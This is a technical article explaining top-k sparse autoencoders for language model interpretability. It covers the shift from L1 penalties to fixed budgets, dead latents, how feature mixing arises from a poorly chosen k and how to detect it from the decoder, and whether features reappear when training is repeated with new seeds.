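# Top-k sparse autoencoders for language model activations: the fixed budget and added sparsity penalties

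## From an L1 penalty to a top-k budget

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one to try to make that activity readable. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set it learned in training. Researchers can then collect the passages in which one direction appears and check whether they have anything in common, such as nested quotation marks or profanity.

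SAEs differ mainly in how they limit the number of directions used to reconstruct each vector. Early SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty in the training loss. A top-k SAE instead has a fixed budget, keeping the k strongest directions for each vector and discarding the rest. This change removed a clear defect of the penalty, but it did not guarantee that each direction represents one concept.

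### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading a language model's activation vector one coordinate, or neuron, at a time rarely works, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation is superposition. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features (concepts that researchers assume the model represents) than it has dimensions, but with some interference, so that one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because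 two rare features are seldom active together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained to fit five synthetic features into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They warned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, so superposition in language models remains a well-motivated hypothesis.

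### The autoencoder and the L1 penalty

If a model does store sparse features along overlapping directions, the task is to recover those directions from the activation vectors alone. An SAE attempts this with two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here x is the activation vector, with d entries, and z is the hidden layer, with many more. An SAE for the small model Pythia-70m might have 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, while the largest top-k SAE discussed below has 16 million hidden units. Each hidden unit, called a latent, has one row of the encoder matrix, which determines when it activates, and one column of the decoder matrix, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent can't subtract its direction. A latent may or may not correspond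 to a feature of the model, so the two have separate names.

The reconstruction loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². On its own it is not enough: with more latents than dimensions, an SAE can copy its input by switching on a great many latents at once, and nothing then encourages any single one to be meaningful. The obvious remedy is to limit L0, the average number of non-zero latents per input. But a count changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Early SAEs used the L1 norm as a stand-in, which for non-negative activations is simply their sum:

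$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The weight λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. An SAE could reduce the penalty to almost zero without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and scaling up the decoder columns to compensate. Fixing each decoder column at length one during training prevents this.

The trouble is that L1 charges for the size of an activation as well as for its presence. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, work this out for the smallest possible case: one dimension and one feature, which is either absent or present with strength 1. When the feature is present and the SAE reports activation a, the loss is (a − 1)² + λa. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 1 − λ/2. So with λ = 0.2 the best available SAE reports 0.9 where the truth is 1. If the feature has strength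 g, the answer becomes g − λ/2, and any feature weaker than λ/2 disappears altogether. (Their general version divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, which only rescales λ.)

Wright and Sharkey observed this shrinkage in SAEs trained on each layer of Pythia-70m. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions had on average less than 90% of the length of the original vectors. They then froze the encoder and retrained the decoder without the penalty, adding a scaling factor for each latent. This reduced the reconstruction error by about 9% and the damage to the language model's predictions by 24%. In the layer they studied closely, the size of the correction correlated strongly with how often a feature occurred, although in the toy case frequency should have no effect on shrinkage.

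Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE trained under L1 may also have learned worse directions, which rescaling cannot repair. They argue that the encoder has two jobs. It detects which latents should be active, where a sparsity penalty is useful, and estimates how active they should be, where the penalty only introduces bias. Their Gated SAE separates the two jobs and penalises only detection. Top-k separates them more crudely, by keeping the k largest latents without penalising their size.

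People also usually blame L1 for dead latents, meaning latents that never activate on the evaluation data. When a latent improves the reconstruction too little to offset its L1 penalty, training drives its activation down. Once its input to the ReLU is negative on every example, it outputs zero, receives no gradient, and cannot recover. In the Pythia SAEs, between 6 and 422 of the 2,048 latents in each layer never fired. In a much larger SAE that Templeton and co-workers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. However, removing L1 does not by itself solve this problem, as the next part shows.

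### The top-k step, with five latents

A top-k SAE keeps the encoder and decoder but drops the L1 penalty. The loss is just the reconstruction error, and sparsity comes from an extra step between the encoder and decoder. For example, with five latents and a budget of k = 2, the encoder first computes a raw score for each latent, called the pre-activation. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, then the top-k step keeps the two largest values and sets the others to zero.

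| Latent | Pre-activation | After ReLU | After top-2 | Reconstruction gradient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | yes |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | yes |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | no |

Notice that latents 1 and 4 come through at full strength. Nothing has shaved a constant amount off them.

Suppose the activation vector is x = (2.5, 1.5), the biases are zero, and the decoder directions of latents 1 and 4 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The reconstruction is 2.1 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (2.1, 1.6). The error x − x̂ is (0.4, −0.1), and its squared length is 0.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to a kept activation is −2 times the dot product of that latent's direction with the error, or −0.8 for latent 1 and +0.2 for latent 4. Gradient descent adjusts their encoder rows so that latent 1 activates more strongly on such inputs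 and latent 4 slightly less. It also turns their decoder directions slightly to reduce the error.

The other three latents get no gradient from this input, because their decoder columns are multiplied by zero and the top-k step blocks any gradient to their encoder rows. Latent 2 would also have been zero under plain ReLU, but latents 3 and 5 had positive activations (0.9 and 0.3) that the top-k step set to zero. Such discarded values are called off-support activations. In an L1 SAE, they would have entered the reconstruction and received a gradient from both terms of the loss. In a top-k SAE, the loss on this input would be the same whether latent 3's activation was 0.1 or 1.5.

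This holds even if latent 3 would have been useful. If its direction were (0.8, −0.6), adding it at strength 0.38 would cut the squared error from 0.17 to about 0.03, but the gradient does not reflect that improvement. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) takes these unconstrained activations as the starting point for adding a sparsity penalty back to top-k. Its experiments are on image models.

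Most latents go without a gradient only temporarily. Latent 3 falls outside the top two here, but it may rank among them on the next input and receive a gradient then. A latent that falls outside the top k on every input never trains, so top-k selection can itself produce dead latents.

### Reviving dead latents

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of latents died in their top-k SAEs when they took no countermeasures. Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss, AuxK. During training they flag a latent as dead once it has gone some set number of tokens, typically 10 million, without activating. For each input they compute the error that the ordinary reconstruction leaves, e = x − x̂. Then they take the strongest of the flagged latents, typically 512 of them, decode those alone into an estimate ê of the error, and add a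 second squared error to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

with α typically 1/32. The dead latents thereby get a gradient towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct, and some become strong enough to win places in the top k again. The extra term raises the cost of training by about 10%.

It works together with an initialisation that starts each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. With both in place, 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE. The ReLU baselines in the same paper, which used an L1 penalty and had their own countermeasures, had about as few dead latents as the top-k SAEs or fewer. Dead latents are therefore a weak reason to prefer top-k to L1.

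AuxK also has no effect on latent 3 in the example. It applies only to latents that have been inactive for a long time, not to an otherwise active latent that narrowly misses the budget on one input.

### Gao and colleagues' case for top-k

Makhzani and Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied it to language models in 2024. They trained top-k SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models up to GPT-4. Their largest run on GPT-4 used 40 billion tokens.

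*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives four reasons for replacing the L1 penalty with top-k. First, the L1 penalty causes shrinkage. Second, top-k lets the trainer set L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it, which also makes it easy to compare two SAEs at equal sparsity. Third, top-k reconstructed activations better than the ReLU baseline at the same sparsity, and the gap widened as the number of latents grew, although at 32,768 latents top-k only matched the Gated SAE. Fourth, top-k helps interpretability by removing small activations, so a randomly chosen example on which a latent fires is more likely to fit the latent's apparent meaning.

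To test the shrinkage claim directly, they took a trained SAE, recorded which latents it activated on each input, froze that choice along with the decoder, and adjusted only the sizes of the activations to minimise reconstruction error. If training had shrunk the activations, this adjustment should raise them on average. It did for ReLU SAEs, but for top-k SAEs the corrections were smaller and showed no preferred direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the procedure and found the same pattern. The adjustment raised the L1 SAE's activations by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, while the mean top-k activation did not change.

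I think that is good evidence for the mechanism, but in Gao and colleagues' language model SAEs, the refinement closed only part of the gap between ReLU and top-k. Something besides shrinkage must explain the rest, plausibly worse directions learned under L1.

The interpretability argument has less support. Gao and colleagues checked it with an automatic method that describes each latent by short token patterns. These descriptions caught over 1.5 times as many of the true activations for top-k SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, at slightly lower precision. They acknowledge that the method can express only very simple patterns, and report that many random activations, especially in GPT-4, still did not fit a single meaning. They also list the fixed budget as a limitation, since every token gets exactly k latents whether or not that many are needed, and they thought it would be better to fix only the average.

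### BatchTopK and JumpReLU

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the fixed budget of k latents per input. The method pools the activations from a training batch of n inputs and keeps the n × k largest, so one input may use many latents and another very few. Which latents are kept for one input then depends on the other inputs in the batch, so after training the method switches to a single fixed threshold and zeroes every activation below it. The threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches.

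JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. It passes pre-activations above θ through unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so active latents are not shrunk. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) learn the thresholds during training with a penalty on L0 itself. That penalty has no ordinary gradient, so they approximate one using the inputs whose pre-activations fall close to the threshold. However, L0 again depends on a coefficient λ that the trainer has to tune.

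Gao and colleagues observe that top-k behaves like a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k latents pass.

### How researchers score an SAE

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

where x̄ is the mean activation vector. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean. Some papers report the fraction on the right instead, as normalised mean squared error. Comparisons make sense only at similar L0 and a similar number of latents. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every point in the space, and it would tell nobody anything.

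A small reconstruction error can still affect something the model needs, so researchers also run the language model with x̂ in place of x and measure how much its next-token loss (cross-entropy) rises. Many papers convert this rise into "loss recovered", where 100% is the intact model and 0% is the model with the activation set to zero. The zero baseline is very easy to beat, so the plain increase in loss is a safer measure. The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions had the loss of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

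Neither measure says whether a latent means anything to a person. Automated explanation scoring tries to fill this in using other language models. In the pipeline of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, an explainer model sees 40 short passages on which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. A scorer model then receives only the description and has to make predictions from it:

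- In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in each.
- In fuzzing, the passages have certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent really fires.

A description can score well on detection if it gets the topic right but the token wrong, and on fuzzing if it names the right tokens but misses the context they need. A large gap between the two scores is therefore informative. Descriptions that are too broad can score well on both. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which the description "the word stop" scored highly under an earlier method. The same could easily happen with detection, because randomly drawn non-activating passages will seldom contain "stop". Some latents are also easier to understand from their effect on the output than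 from the text that triggers them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Sparse probing tests for concepts chosen in advance, such as the language of a text or a person's profession, so it can only find concepts that somebody included in a dataset. It trains a simple classifier to predict the concept from a handful of latents, often one or five. High accuracy means that those few latents capture the concept. (Papers also call the number of latents k, but it is unrelated to the SAE's budget.) SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite, uses five datasets. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 and selects the strength of the classifier's regularisation by cross-validation.

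All of these scores except reconstruction are noisy at the scale that matters for small changes to training. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different evaluation seeds. Two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents, and by at least 0.016 for automated explanations, to be reliably different. When Chanin compared four close variants of one SAE design, training each from three seeds, only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants with confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes, and the last tested whether latents separate related attributes. An SAE with a light extra penalty is also a close variant of the SAE without it, so the penalty's effect could easily be too small for these benchmarks to detect.

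Two complaints about top-k SAEs concern the learned directions, which these scores measure only indirectly. One is feature mixing, where a single latent's direction contains parts of several features; a badly chosen k is a suspected cause. The other is that learned features can vary substantially with the random seed, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* notes.

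## Choosing k: how a wrong budget mixes features

When an input contains more than k features, a top-k SAE cannot represent each one with its own latent. It can still lower its reconstruction error by mixing features, which means pointing latents along combinations of features that often occur together. Most of the evidence for this comes from synthetic data, where researchers know the true features, but sweeps over k on two small language models show signs of the same problem.

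### Two features and a budget of one

Suppose the activation vectors contain only two features, f0 and f1, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Of ten inputs, three contain both features, one contains only f0, one only f1, and five neither. The SAE has two latents, no biases and k = 1. A latent's activation is the projection of the input onto its decoder direction, and the top-k step keeps the larger of the two activations. The table gives the squared error on each kind of input for two choices of decoder directions.

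| Input | Inputs out of ten | Latents along f0 and f1 | Latents along f0 and (f0 + f1)/√2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both features | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Only f0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only f1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.30 | 0.05 |

With separate latents, the SAE loses one whole feature on each of the three inputs that contain both. A latent along the diagonal, (f0 + f1)/√2, reconstructs those three exactly. Its only mistake is on the input with f1 alone, which it reconstructs as half of f0 plus half of f1. (Tilting the diagonal latent slightly towards f1 gives the best possible pair, with an error of about 0.046.)

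The mixed SAE reconstructs better but is harder to interpret correctly. Its f0 latent activates on only one of the four inputs that contain f0, because top-k selects the diagonal latent on the other three. Adding the diagonal direction to the model's activations to strengthen f1 would strengthen f0 equally. With k = 2, separate latents reconstruct all ten inputs exactly, so mixing no longer improves reconstruction.

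Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove two theorems about this incentive. The first covers two features with k = 1. Let P₁₂ be the probability that both features occur together, P₁ the probability that f1 occurs alone, and m the strength of any active feature. The expected error is P₁₂m² for separate latents and P₁m²/2 for the diagonal latent. The example has P₁₂ = 0.3, P₁ = 0.1 and m = 1, which gives the errors of 0.30 and 0.05 in the table. The diagonal latent has the lower expected error whenever P₁₂ is more than half of P₁.

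The second theorem allows any number of perpendicular features and any k, and shows that a small amount of mixing always helps. Consider inputs on which the SAE keeps latent i and discards latent j, although feature j is present. Call this event A. If latent i tilts by a small amount ε towards feature j, it recovers some of what is missing. At ε = 0 the expected loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

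which is negative. The cost on all other inputs grows only with ε². In the example, tilting the f1 latent a tenth of the way towards f0 lowers the error on each input with both features from 1 to 0.80, and raises the error on the input with f1 alone from 0 to just 0.01. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and gradient descent would move away from it if training started there.

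Event A can occur whenever some input has more than k active features, whatever the average is. The ten inputs in the example average 0.8 features, which is below the budget of 1, but three of them exceed it. A BatchTopK SAE with an average budget of 0.8 could activate two latents on each of those three inputs and reconstruct all ten. A plain top-k SAE applies the same k to every input, so it may need a k well above the average number of features.

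Two-feature results do not always hold in larger settings. For an SAE-like objective with an L1 penalty and a feature that occurs only together with its parent, the best pair of directions is provably the same as in the table, with one on the parent and one on the diagonal. But *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) did not find this merging in L1 SAEs trained on many such features. Their directions stayed spread out and turned only slowly towards the true features. The question for a sparsity budget is whether SAEs with more features and ordinary training also mix features.

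### Toy models with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic activations. In the smaller model, five perpendicular features each occur 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. Feature f0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for f1 to f4 each gained a positive component of f0 but none of one another's features.

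When the correlation was −0.4 instead, the same latents picked up a negative component of f0. This would matter for language, where most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of Harry Potter, which has no meaning. Mixing increased with the strength of the correlation and with the shortfall in L0. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features.

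The second theorem predicts only part of this. It requires only that features occur together, so it predicts mixing even when they are uncorrelated, but the trained SAEs did not mix features at zero correlation. It also can't produce a negative component, because both strengths in the formula are positive. This is probably because the proof leaves out the decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of a feature that the latents often miss. Mixing then improves reconstruction only by correcting that average, upwards for features that tend to occur with a latent's own feature and downwards for features that tend not to.

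The larger toy model has 50 features with random correlations in a 100-dimensional space, and a true L0 of 11. The SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

To confirm that the loss caused the mixing, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the 50 true features and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents mixed features.

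### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

An SAE can also mix features because it has too few latents in total. When it has a latent for one feature but none for a correlated one, the existing latent absorbs part of the missing feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this effect feature hedging in *Feature Hedging*. *Sparse but Wrong* treats mixing under a small budget as another form of hedging.

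The simplest experiments use one latent and two features. The latent should represent the first feature and ignore the second. The experiments vary how often the second feature occurs with and without the first.

| Relation between the features | Second feature's frequency when the first is present | Frequency when the first is absent | What the latent absorbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing |
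| Second occurs only with the first | 20% | 0% | A positive component |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A positive component, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | A negative component |

When the features were independent, the decoder bias absorbed the second feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency. This fits the explanation above for why the toy SAEs didn't mix uncorrelated features.

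The positively correlated row is relevant to whether a sparsity penalty could help a top-k SAE. A latent that absorbs part of the second feature also activates when that feature occurs alone, and the L1 penalty discourages this extra activity. The latent mixed the features with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1. Even in this favourable setting, L1 removed only this kind of mixing. It had no such effect in the other two cases, because a latent causes no extra activity by absorbing a feature that never occurs alone or by having a negative component.

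People often discuss hedging together with feature absorption, which has a different cause. In absorption, the SAE has a latent for each feature, but the sparsity pressure keeps a general latent from firing when a more specific one is active. For example, a latent for US cities might not fire on New York because New York has its own latent. Widening an SAE makes absorption worse but reduces hedging.

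Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. For comparison, they trained an unextended copy on the same tokens. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents now represent, the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones by more than chance. In one test on Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, a new latent fired on references to CSS stylesheets in HTML code. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used to link a page to its stylesheets.

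By this measure, hedging in Gemma-2-2b was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536. A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a narrow width did. The test can understate the effect of a low k, because it detects only mixing that extra latents can undo, and adding latents without raising k doesn't help when the budget is too small. BatchTopK SAEs also hedged more than L1 SAEs, which Chanin and colleagues think may be because L1 discourages positive hedging.

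### Why sparsity–reconstruction plots can mislead

Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for the 50-feature toy model, comparing trained SAEs with an SAE built from the true features. Below the true L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower error. In that range, researchers using this rule would prefer a training method that mixed features over one that recovered every feature perfectly.

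Gao and colleagues' finding that top-k has lower error than ReLU at equal L0 is thus weak evidence about the quality of the latents. Likewise, if k is too small and an added sparsity penalty reduces the mixing of features, explained variance could fall even though the latents have improved.

On more realistic synthetic data, too, the SAEs that reconstruct activations best are not the ones that recover features best. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features with correlations and parent–child relations, with an average of 34 features active in each activation. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, since an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, had the highest explained variance but recovered the features poorly.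 Matryoshka SAEs, which make nested subsets of the latents each reconstruct the input, recovered features best despite poor explained variance. Strengthening the correlations between features raised explained variance but made the latents slightly less accurate at detecting features.

### When k is too large

The abstract of *Sparse but Wrong* describes mixing when k is too large or too small, but the evidence for harm is stronger when it is too small. In the 50-feature model, many latents remained unmixed at an L0 of 18, while none did at an L0 of 5. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests plain top-k SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, where the true L0 is 34. Raising k from 20 to 100 increased the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent from 0.64 to 0.83.

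That score measures only directions, and a latent with a good direction can still fire on the wrong inputs. On SynthSAEBench, a higher L0 made latents fire on more of the inputs that contained their feature, but also on more that didn't. In a later audit on this data, Chanin found that as L0 rose, latents continued to match the true directions well, but for most designs the accuracy of their firing peaked and then fell. A k that is somewhat too large may therefore be tolerable for steering a model, which relies on good directions, but less so for using latents as detectors.

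### Detecting mixing from the decoder

On a language model nobody knows the true features, so a trainer needs a sign of mixing that does not depend on them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average similarity between decoder directions. If many latents absorb the same feature, their directions become more alike. For h latents with decoder directions dᵢ, the measure is

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

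In the two-feature example, separate latents score 0 and the mixed pair scores 0.71. More generally, if latents i and j contain a shared feature g in proportions γᵢ and γⱼ and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is γᵢγⱼ. The absolute value in the formula stops positive and negative mixing from cancelling.

In the 50-feature toy model, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. Squeezing the 50 features into 40 dimensions made the features themselves overlap, but the minimum was still roughly at the true L0.

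A single value of c_dec means little as a measure of mixing, because random directions in d dimensions have cosines of typical size 1/√d, and related concepts in a language model may have similar directions without any mixing. Only the change in c_dec across a sweep of k, with everything else fixed, is informative.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, with three seeds at each L0. They then computed c_dec and scored the SAEs by sparse probing on over 100 tasks.

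For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. For Gemma it rose sharply at low L0, but above that it stayed nearly flat over a long range, and the lowest point fell somewhere inside the flat part. In both models the elbow, where the curve turns sharply upwards as L0 falls, was at an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing also peaked there. Sweeps on layer 12 of Gemma gave a similar result, with the minimum for BatchTopK again near 200. (JumpReLU SAEs had theirs between 250 and 300.)

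Most of the openly available SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on the website Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. Their sweeps support this for the Gemma and Llama layers and the SAE width they tested, but for other models it is an extrapolation.

The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. An SAE with a small k could do badly at probing because it discards the relevant latent on many inputs, even if that latent's direction is clean. The jump in c_dec makes mixing the more plausible cause, but the sweeps cannot separate the two. As Chanin points out, the classifier can also set its own threshold for each latent, so probing does not penalise latents for firing too often at high L0. On the synthetic data, probes for single features with 16 latents scored above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE,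 even though the match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured how strongly inputs project onto the decoder directions. If latents mix many features, an arbitrary input should overlap a little with most decoder directions, positively or negatively, and the projections should spread widely around zero. The spread was wide at an L0 of 10 and at an L0 of 2,000, but much narrower at 200.

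At k = 750 the histogram of projections was narrower still, but a separate hump appeared above 10. They interpret this to mean that some latents had become cleaner than at k = 200 while others had become more mixed. A BatchTopK SAE applies the same threshold to every latent, although features differ in how strongly they occur. A threshold low enough to detect a weak feature may let the latent for a strong feature fire when that feature is absent. One global budget can then be too low for some latents and too high for others, so no choice of k would suit them all. This is a guess based on the shape of the histogram, since they did not trace the hump to particular latents.

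### A procedure for choosing k

When the right k is uncertain, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on the 50-feature model favour starting high and lowering it over starting low and raising it. They started one SAE with an L0 of 20 and another with an L0 of 2, moved both linearly to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and then trained them for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones at the end.

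A probable reason is that the loss favours mixed latents when L0 is too low, and these form a local minimum that the SAE cannot easily leave later. The loss gives no comparable incentive to mix features when L0 is too high. The test covers only a toy model, so this is a sensible precaution for language models rather than an established result.

Together with the sweeps, it suggests the following procedure:

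1. Fix the layer, the number of latents and the training data. Train SAEs at widely spaced values of k, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, with several seeds for each.
2. Plot c_dec against k and find the elbow. Going down from large k, this is the last value before the similarity climbs sharply. The lowest point of the curve is a poor guide if the curve is flat around it.
3. Score the SAEs around the elbow by sparse probing, preferably with sae-probes, and check that performance peaks near the same k.
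4. Train the final SAE from a larger k and lower it gradually to the chosen value. In the toy test the starting value was nearly twice the target, and the last sixth of training ran at the target.

Changing the number of latents means repeating the sweep. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because the SAE could represent only the more common half of the features. Hedging remained even at the best L0. The choice of k also affects how many latents reappear when the SAE is retrained with a new seed.

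The number of latents the probe may use in step 3 matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 16. In Chanin's comparison of close variants, the one-latent and five-latent versions of sae-probes separated the variants, but the 16-latent version gave a different winner for each training seed. Larger differences in k are easier to detect, and sae-probes separated SAEs with a k of 50 from those with a k of 100 fairly well.

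The sweep takes a lot of compute, since six values with three seeds each means 18 training runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically within one run, changing it every 100 steps to follow the slope of c_dec downwards. This worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones, partly because the slope is shallow near the best value.

Because the minimum of c_dec can be broad, they recommend it mainly for ruling out values of k that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too small. They also note that its relation to probing performance is imperfect, particularly at high L0. They think it is most useful for models where nobody has labelled concepts to probe for, such as those trained on biological or chemical data.

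The idea of a correct k also depends on assumptions that language models may not meet. Every feature in the toy models is a single direction, but researchers have found concepts in language models that form circles. An SAE may need several latents to represent such a concept, and the elbow would then reflect the number of latents needed rather than the number of concepts present.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain top-k SAEs, but they expect the same results because BatchTopK differs only in pooling the selection across a batch. The incentive to mix features should carry over, since the second theorem is about plain top-k, but the best value of k may differ. In the five-feature model, even if the features were independent, about a third of inputs would contain three or more of them. BatchTopK handles those inputs at an L0 of 2 by using fewer latents on other inputs, but a plain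 top-k SAE with k = 2 would have too few latents for every one of them. An elbow measured with BatchTopK is therefore better treated as a lower bound on the best k for plain top-k.

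## Retraining with new seeds: which features come back

Two top-k SAEs trained on the same activations with the same settings can learn quite different latents if their weights start from different random values. A latent may therefore reflect an accident of one training run rather than something in the language model. In retraining experiments, fewer latents reappear as k grows, which complicates the choice of k.

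### Matching latents between runs

Latent 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 500 in another, because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Researchers therefore compare directions. They choose one SAE as the anchor, take the decoder direction of one of its latents, and look for the most similar direction in each retrained SAE. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.7, they count the latent as present there. The reappearance rate of latent i is the share of retrained SAEs in which it is present:

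$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

Here N is the number of retrained SAEs, dᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the latent's direction in the anchor, and dⱼ⁽ˢ⁾ is the direction of latent j in retrained SAE s. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a latent's best matches in four retrained SAEs have cosines of 0.95, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.52, its reappearance rate is 75%.

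This definition comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They pair the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

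Random directions in several hundred dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, confirmed this by randomly rotating all of one SAE's directions together, after which no latent had a match above the threshold. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. A high reappearance rate therefore can't rule out feature mixing, because the diagonal latent in the two-feature example, (f0 + f1)/√2, has a cosine of 0.71 with f0 and would count as a reappearance of a clean f0 latent.

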